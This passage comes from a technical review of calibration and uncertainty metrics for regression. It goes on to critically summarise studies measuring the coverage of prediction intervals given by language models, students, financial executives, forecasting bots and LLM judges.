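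The CRPS and the interval score penalise a miss in proportion to its distance, so these cases add much less to them than to the NLL. This probably explains why the NLL was the only proper score that worsened. If the outcomes were rescaled from 0 to 1, only about 1.5% of cases would be affected, but they could still dominate the NLL if $\epsilon$ were very small.

### Errors that the benchmark left out

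None of the four kinds of damage makes all the intervals too wide. CWC would have done badly on a test that did, because the coverage of correct intervals often falls just short of the nominal level by chance and incurs the penalty. With 1,000 cases and 95% intervals, a forecaster who overstated every standard deviation by 10% would improve the expected CWC by about a third.

The benchmark also did not test whether a forecaster could exploit a measure. Random intervals score better on CWC than the correct ones in Pinson and Tastu's example, and a forecaster who issues the same historical distribution every day has an ENCE of zero.

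Wibbeke and colleagues credit ENCE with needing no settings, but the evaluator has to choose the number of bins. They repeated the analysis with 7 and 15 bins and found little change. This is reassuring for comparisons before and after damage, where the number of bins stays the same, but not for comparisons between studies, where it may differ. Pernot showed that a perfect forecaster's ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins, so going from 7 to 15 bins raises it by 46%. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) used 15 bins for every method for consistency, which is the right precaution within one study.

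In the abstract of the journal version, Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues (2026) limit their conclusion to their "Gaussian uncertainty-based test framework". Even within that framework, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that ENCE and CWC react strongly when normal forecasts become overconfident or biased. It is not good evidence that they are more accurate measures than the interval score.

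### An earlier preference for Kuleshov's error

*Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a smaller comparison, reached a different conclusion. It compared Kuleshov's error, the NLL and two measures of whether stated uncertainty is higher where errors are larger. One is Spearman's rank correlation between uncertainty and error. The other, the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), removes the most uncertain cases step by step and records the average error of the rest. It then compares this curve with the curve from removing the cases with the largest errors first. AUSE is zero when uncertainty ranks the cases in the same order as error.

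They trained an ensemble and an energy-based network (which can represent distributions of any shape) on four artificial datasets. One had constant noise, another had noise that varied with the input, a third had noise that split the outcomes into two branches, and the fourth had a gap in the training data. Because they generated the data, they could also score the true distribution.

On the data with two branches, the ensemble predicted their midpoint with a wide spread. Its AUSE was 0.007, almost perfect, because the distance from the midpoint to either branch was predictable. Kuleshov's error was 0.023 for the ensemble and 0.002 for the energy-based network, which had learned both branches. On the data with constant noise, even the true distribution had an AUSE of 0.59, because every case was equally uncertain and the cases couldn't be meaningfully ranked. AUSE is therefore useful for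 deciding which forecasts to distrust, but it can't show whether intervals have the right coverage.

Both models failed on the data with a gap, and which was worse depended on the measure. The ensemble had the lower Kuleshov's error (0.015 against 0.030), but the energy-based network had the lower NLL (31 against 36).

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues preferred Kuleshov's error because it has a known lower limit of zero and was the most stable as the test set grew from 8 to 65,536 cases. They saw no meaningful bias in any measure beyond 64 cases. The small scale of Kuleshov's error makes it look more stable than it is. For a perfect forecaster with $N$ independent cases, the expected squared gap at level $p$ is $p(1-p)/N$. The sum over nine equally weighted levels from 10% to 90% is $1.65/N$.

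With 64 cases, a perfect forecaster has an expected Kuleshov error of 0.026. That is more than the 0.014 that a forecaster who states a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1 would have with unlimited data. With 1,000 cases, the perfect forecaster's expected error falls to 0.0017, and the two are easy to tell apart. Kuleshov's error is stable enough for test sets of that size, as Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues also conclude, but not for much smaller ones.

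Their last test used a network that estimates depth from pairs of camera images. As they added noise to the images, the average error rose from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels, but Kuleshov's error improved from 0.27 to 0.17. They take this as a sign that the network can quantify its uncertainty on noisy images. The improvement would also occur if the network had overstated its uncertainty on clean images and its errors had then grown to match. In either case, Kuleshov's error improved while the forecasts got much worse, which is a reason to report it alongside a proper score.

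### Heavy tails favour counting hits

Neither comparison tested the measures on heavy-tailed errors, which are common in real data. Wibbeke and colleagues removed outliers from their datasets and simulated normal errors, while Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues used normal noise in all four artificial datasets. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, examined nine published sets of predictions in chemistry and materials science and found that many of the distributions of errors and stated variances had heavy tails.

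Pernot compared two tests of whether stated standard deviations are the right size overall. The first compares the root mean variance with the root mean squared error. The second divides each error by its stated standard deviation, squares the results and averages them, which should give 1. The two tests sometimes reached opposite conclusions on the same data. In simulations with 5,000 calibrated cases, the first was biased when errors had heavy tails, because a few extreme values dominated the averages. The second was less sensitive but also failed in the most extreme cases. Pernot expects the same problem to affect ENCE, which makes the first test's comparison within each bin.

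Counting how many outcomes fall inside their intervals avoids much of this, because an enormous miss counts the same as a narrow one. Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, tested this on 33 sets of predicted materials properties. For each set, he took the forecast plus or minus 1.96 stated standard deviations as a 95% interval. He then checked whether the confidence interval for the measured coverage overlapped the range from 94.5% to 95.5%.

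The coverage test was reliable for 23 of the 33 sets. Of these, 18 passed, and the other 5 had coverage slightly above the target but no higher than 97%. The average squared ratio was reliable for 17 sets, and the two tests agreed on 13 of them. Neither test was reliable for the other 10 of the 33 sets because their tails were so heavy.

Counting hits is a weaker check than the average squared ratio of error to forecast standard deviation when errors are normal, but a stronger one when their tails are heavy. Suppose a forecaster understates the standard deviation by 10% and the evaluator has 1,000 cases. With normal errors, the average squared ratio is about 5.2 standard errors from 1, while the coverage of 95% intervals is about 4.0 standard errors from its target. With errors from a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the distances are about 2.6 and 3.2 standard errors,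 respectively.

Pernot's method works only at the 95% level. By coincidence, the range of plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations contains close to 95% of outcomes for a normal distribution and for most heavy-tailed ones. This does not hold for plus or minus one standard deviation, a range that contained too many outcomes in all 33 sets. A set can therefore pass at 95% while its narrower intervals are wrong, so passing supports the stated standard deviations and the 95% intervals but not the whole predictive distribution.

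Passing shows only that coverage is right on average, so Pernot split each of the 18 sets that passed into 20 groups by stated standard deviation. Coverage was roughly even across the groups in most sets, but in the worst set it was clearly wrong in 4 groups.

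## What coverage measurements have found for language models and people

People and language models can state a prediction interval when asked, without using a formula or past errors. The measured coverage of these intervals is usually far below the nominal level, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the questions and the wording of the request.

### Eleven language models on questions from the news

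Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, tested eleven models on 1,000 numerical questions, such as how large the silver market's supply deficit would be in 2025. They generated the questions from news articles with answers dated between September 2025 and January 2026, and used only models whose training data ended before September 2025. In the main test, each model could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025 before giving a median and a 90% interval. These are the results for eight of the models, with binomial standard errors for 1,000 questions:

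| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 1.3 |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 1.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 1.5 |

Chance can't explain the shortfall from 90%, which is more than eight standard errors even for the best model, or the 17.6-point gap between the best and worst models. The order of neighbouring models is much less certain. The difference between two models has a standard error of about 1.9 points if their hits are independent, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Grok 4 could be luck, and the 0.7-point difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 is too small to rank them. A paired comparison, which uses only the questions where one model hit and the other missed, would be more sensitive.

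The shortfall on real forecasts may be larger than the table suggests. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to filter out questions that a model could answer from memory or from the articles, but the answers to two of their three published examples were public before September 2025: the $300 billion a year in climate finance that rich countries promised in November 2024, and the death toll of the Air India crash of June 2025. Intervals for numbers that are easy to look up should almost always contain the true value, so such questions may raise the measured coverage.

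### What the score adds to the coverage

Qin and Andriushchenko also calculated the interval score on the logarithmic scale. GPT-5.4 scored 7.32. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage but a clearly better (lower) score. They conclude that GPT-5.1 concentrates its intervals around plausible outcomes instead of widening them.

The average score alone doesn't support that explanation, because a lower score can come from narrower intervals or from smaller misses. With natural logarithms, an interval from 100 to 200 has a width of 0.69. A true answer of 400 would add a penalty of 13.9, and one of 2,000 would add 46. For width alone to produce the average score of 7.32, the upper end would typically have to be about 1,500 times the lower end, so misses probably account for most of the score. The same doubt applies to their claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a poor score and 68% coverage, gives wide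 intervals that still miss. Separate averages for width, misses below and misses above would show whether either explanation is right.

They also report that the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 improved when they asked for 95% intervals instead of 80% ones. Scores at different levels aren't on the same scale, since the penalty factor is 10 at the 80% level and 40 at the 95% level. In the running example, the correct forecaster's expected score rises from 3.51 to 4.68. A lower score at 95% does mean that the extra width removed many heavily penalized misses, but coverage for all the models they tested this way was still below the nominal level, by more at 95% than at 80%.

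### Harder questions and larger numbers

Most models' intervals covered more than 80% of the answers between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65% of those above 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko take this as evidence that models struggle with scale. However, the groups are defined by the true answer, so even a perfect forecaster would have low coverage in the group with the largest answers. Part of the drop may still reflect difficulty with scale, because the question usually reveals the rough size of the answer. Grouping by the model's own median, which the prompt already asks for, would be a fair test.

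The breakdown by number of searches is fairer, because the evaluator knows that number before the outcome. Pooled over all models, coverage was about 86% when a model searched once and 65% when it searched five times. Models seem to search more when a question is hard, but they don't widen their intervals enough. Some of the difference could also come from weaker models searching more often.

Qin and Andriushchenko give another reason to think that models adjust the widths of their intervals. Every model's intervals were wider where its errors were larger, with both measured as a fraction of the true answer. But dividing both by the true answer can create this pattern by itself. Suppose a model gives the interval 80 to 120 for two questions whose answers are 50 and 200. The relative width is 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second, and the relative error of the midpoint is 1.0 for the first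 and 0.5 for the second. The wider interval appears to go with the larger error, although the two intervals are identical.

### Reasoning effort and the wording of the request

Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. With background information but no search, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% at low effort to 72.6% at high effort, which is more than three standard errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 2.7 points, and GPT-5.1 went from 77.1% to 78.4% and then down to 76.0%. Both changes are within the range of chance. (The percentages for the two Claude models are all exact fractions of 918, so some of the 1,000 questions probably went unscored.)

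Leaving the nominal level out of the request had a larger effect. Coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. These lower figures aren't coverage errors, because the request didn't specify 90%, but they show that the intervals users get by default are even narrower than the ones in the table.

### Intervals that barely respond to the level

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used questions from a science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are whole powers of ten, so an answer of 13 means about 10¹³. They asked small models, which newer ones have since replaced, for intervals at several levels. With 500 test questions, GPT-4o-mini had these results, where scores are interval scores in powers of ten:

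| Nominal level | Coverage when asked directly | Coverage from token probabilities | Score when asked directly | Score after conformal correction | Score from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 20.8 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 42.7 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 109.0 | 191.0 |

Each coverage figure in the second column has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the three are compatible with a constant 62%. The penalty factor doubled from the 90% to the 95% level, and the score almost exactly doubled too, as it would if the intervals stayed the same and nearly all of the score came from misses. An evaluator who had tested only the 90% level would have found a shortfall of 27 points but missed the more basic problem that asking for more certainty had almost no effect.

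The conformal correction measures how far each answer in a separate set of questions lies outside the model's interval, and extends both ends of every new interval by one of the largest distances. All the models then had close to nominal coverage, as the method guarantees for similar questions. The improvement in the score is more informative, because the method doesn't guarantee it. Averaged over three models, the score fell by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. The abstract's single figure of 54% matches only GPT-4o-mini's improvement at the 99% level.

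The third method derives intervals from the probabilities a language model gives to each possible next piece of text, called a token, instead of asking the model for an interval. Epstein and colleagues read the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini gave to each whole number as its answer. At the 90% level, this raised coverage from 63% to 85% but worsened the score, so either the new intervals were much wider or the remaining misses were much larger. Judged by coverage alone, this method would have looked better than the original intervals at every level.

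Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model works from a random part of the distribution it should be using and treats that part as the whole. If the part contains a share $\beta$ of the probability, and the full distribution is correct, an interval with nominal level $\lambda$ has coverage $\beta\lambda$. With $\beta = 0.65$, coverage would be 58%, 62% and 64% at the three levels. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was roughly the same, but a constant 62% fits at least as well, so we can't use these figures to distinguish the theory from the simpler explanation that the model gives much the same range at every level.

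### Coverage between 9% and 44%

The lowest coverage figures come from *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), in which eleven models estimated 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The correct values came from survey and health data that the models could have seen in training, but the exact figures don't appear in published sources. The models' 95% intervals contained the correct value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

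Claude Opus 4.5 had between 65% and 73% coverage for 90% intervals in QuantSightBench, so the same model did far worse here at a higher nominal level. The wording may partly explain this. One of Hobor and colleagues' example questions asks for a percentage and a "95% confidence interval". For a survey of 1,000 people in which 40% say yes, the usual 95% confidence interval is only plus or minus 3 points. A model that took the phrase literally would give a similarly narrow range around its guess, even if the guess could be off by 20 points. The results don't separate any effect of the wording from overconfidence.

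Models also declined to answer many questions or asked for clarification. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no valid answer to a quarter of the questions. If models mainly skip the questions they find hardest, their coverage on the full set would be even lower. More reasoning effort made the intervals wider relative to the estimates, but when Hobor and colleagues pooled the models, it didn't change coverage significantly.

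Conformal correction brought most models close to 95% coverage. Hobor and colleagues report that this meant widening the intervals two to five times, but under their formula, cut-offs of 2 to 5 make a typical interval four to ten times as wide. The corrected interval extends the cut-off times the full original width to each side of the estimate, while a typical original interval extends only half its width to each side. Hobor and colleagues also advise collecting at least 15 cases for each model and subject, but a 95% conformal guarantee needs at least 19. With 15, even using the largest past error as the cut-off gives an average coverage of only 93.75%.

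### More width without more hits

Wider intervals don't always have better coverage. *Predictive Credit* (2026) examines whether scientific explanations help forecast experimental results. On machine-learning experiments, 80% intervals contained between 45.8% and 53.5% of outcomes, depending on what information the forecaster had. Fuller information widened the intervals but changed coverage by −2 points (confidence interval −6 to +2).

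In another set of forecasts of a model's accuracy, the average interval width doubled from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, but coverage rose only from 59.2% to 61.3%. If errors were normal and every interval had widened by the same ratio, coverage would have risen to about 91%. The extra width must have gone mostly to intervals that already contained the true value, or to intervals so far off that doubling them wasn't enough. A few enormous intervals can also raise the average width without affecting coverage much, so it would be useful to report the median width too.

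### People's ranges

People's ranges are also too narrow, and psychologists and economists have measured this for decades. In the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard students for quantiles of quantities such as annual egg production in the United States. The students' 50% ranges contained only about a third of the answers. Their 98% ranges missed about 45% of the time, and a group that gave 99.8% ranges missed about 40%. Like GPT-4o-mini, the students hardly distinguished between extreme confidence levels. Feedback on a first round roughly halved the misses, but about a fifth of the answers still fell outside the students' ranges.

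Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman showed in 2004 that coverage depends on how people are asked for a range. When people gave a single range that they were supposed to be 80% certain contained the answer, it did so about 40% of the time. Coverage rose to nearly 60% when they gave separately a low value that the answer had a 90% chance of exceeding and a high value that it had a 90% chance of staying below. The two requests are logically the same. One explanation for the difference is that people search their memory twice when they consider each end separately. Some of the ranges were only 40% as wide as they should have been.

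In real forecasting, people's ranges can still be too narrow when they are asked for each end separately. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey analysed more than 13,300 forecasts of the US stock market's return over the next year, which financial executives had given in quarterly surveys over a decade. The executives gave a low return with a one-in-ten chance of anything worse and a high return with a one-in-ten chance of anything better. These 80% ranges contained the actual return 36% of the time.

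This result is less precise than the number of forecasts suggests, because all the executives in one survey were forecasting the same return and the one-year periods overlap from quarter to quarter. The data contain only about ten separate years. Still, a calibrated forecaster's intervals would contain the return in four or fewer of ten independent years less than 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

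The nominal levels in these studies differ, so the coverage figures are hard to compare directly. Assuming normal errors and intervals with the right centre, one can convert each figure into the width of the intervals as a share of the correct width:

| Who gave the intervals | Nominal level | Coverage | Share of correct width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Alpert and Raiffa | 50% | about 33% | 0.63 |
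| Students, Alpert and Raiffa | 98% | about 55% | 0.32 |
| Financial executives | 80% | 36% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 79.1% | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 61.5% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Epstein and colleagues | 99% | 64% | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 42.6% | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9.5% | 0.06 |

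By this measure, the best models on news questions did better than the students and the executives, but the models could search for information and the students could not. The table also does not show that people are worse calibrated in general, because people and models did not answer the same questions in any of these studies.

### Professional forecasters against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asks language models and people the same questions in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. Participants give full predictive distributions for numerical questions, and Metaculus grades them with proper scores. In spring 2026, a team that combined the ten best AI forecasting programs scored 3.47 points better per question than a team of ten professional forecasters on 21 numerical questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the programs had been 23.2 points worse on numerical questions.

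This is a large improvement, but a score against an opponent doesn't measure calibration, because both teams' intervals could be too narrow. Coverage on 21 questions wouldn't settle this either. With 90% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get 17 or fewer hits (at most 81% coverage) about 15% of the time. Metaculus warns against relying on results by question type because the samples are small. Across all question types, the professionals led by 0.26 points in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), which is far too small a lead to distinguish from a tie.

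### Judges whose intervals span the whole scale

Developers often use one AI model to rate another's output, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. Conformal methods can turn this single rating into an interval for the rating a person would give. Some of these intervals are too wide and cover almost every rating.

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, tested this for models that judge answers about images. One benchmark has 5,717 human ratings from 14 kinds of task. The widest possible interval, from 1 to 5, has a width of 4. For 90% intervals around the ratings of one judge, a 7-billion-parameter model called LLaVA-Critic, they found:

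| Conformal method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| R2CCP, which estimates the whole distribution of ratings | 90.0% | 3.05 |
| Same width for every case | 89.5% | 3.23 |
| CQR, which estimates the two ends as quantiles | 99.6% | 3.95 |
| OrdinalAPS, which treats ratings as ordered categories | 99.9% | 3.99 |

Kumar and colleagues call the last two methods degenerate and choose R2CCP. R2CCP is clearly the best of the four by coverage error and width, but intervals that ignore the judge do almost as well. About 11% of the human ratings are 1, so a fixed interval from 2 to 5 has 88.8% coverage and a width of 3. Widening it to the full scale in a random one-ninth of cases raises coverage to 90% and the average width to 3.11.

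The interval score may even favour an interval covering the full scale over R2CCP's intervals. More than 5% of the ratings are 1 and more than 5% are 5, so a forecaster who knows only the overall distribution would give a central 90% interval of 1 to 5. This interval always contains the rating, so its score is its width, 4. R2CCP's score would be worse if its misses were more than about half a point outside the interval on average. On a five-value scale, over-coverage can be unavoidable for a correct forecast with little information.

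Rounding the ends of intervals to whole ratings adds to the over-coverage. An interval from 2.2 to 3.9, which contains only the rating 3, can become 2 to 4. With this adjustment, R2CCP's coverage rose from 90.0% to 98.1% and its interval width from 3.05 to 3.60.

The same judge and method gave much narrower intervals on a benchmark of 8,726 image captions, with an average width of 0.68 and 89.9% coverage. Several people had rated each caption, so the average rating was less noisy, and the judge's ratings correlated at 0.91 with the human ratings, compared with 0.40 on the first benchmark. The wide intervals there therefore arise largely because the judge's ratings only weakly predict a single person's rating on mixed tasks.

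Prediction intervals based on a language model's ratings of text can cover too much or too little, sometimes on the same data. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied several interval methods to ratings by GPT-4o mini, with a coverage target of 90%. For the same judge and human ratings of about 200 answers to reading questions that require reasoning, one version of CQR had 98.6% coverage and a width of 3.91, while a method called CHR had 68.9% coverage and a width of 1.86.

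A conformal method that averages 69% coverage over 30 random splits of the data has not met its guarantee. Because the splits are random, they rule out the usual explanation, a change between past and new cases. One possible cause is fitting the prediction model on the same cases that set the cut-off, which makes past errors look too small. The low coverage reveals a fault in the procedure and is weak evidence about the judge.

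*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines the intervals of three text judges and reports the same trade-off, in which the methods that reliably reach 90% coverage have the widest intervals. The final step corrects the combined interval using 10% of the data, which is about 20 cases for the reasoning tasks. With so few cases, the cut-off is the second-largest error, and the true coverage varies between calibration samples with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Averaging over 30 random splits hides this variation, but someone who used the method once would be exposed to it.
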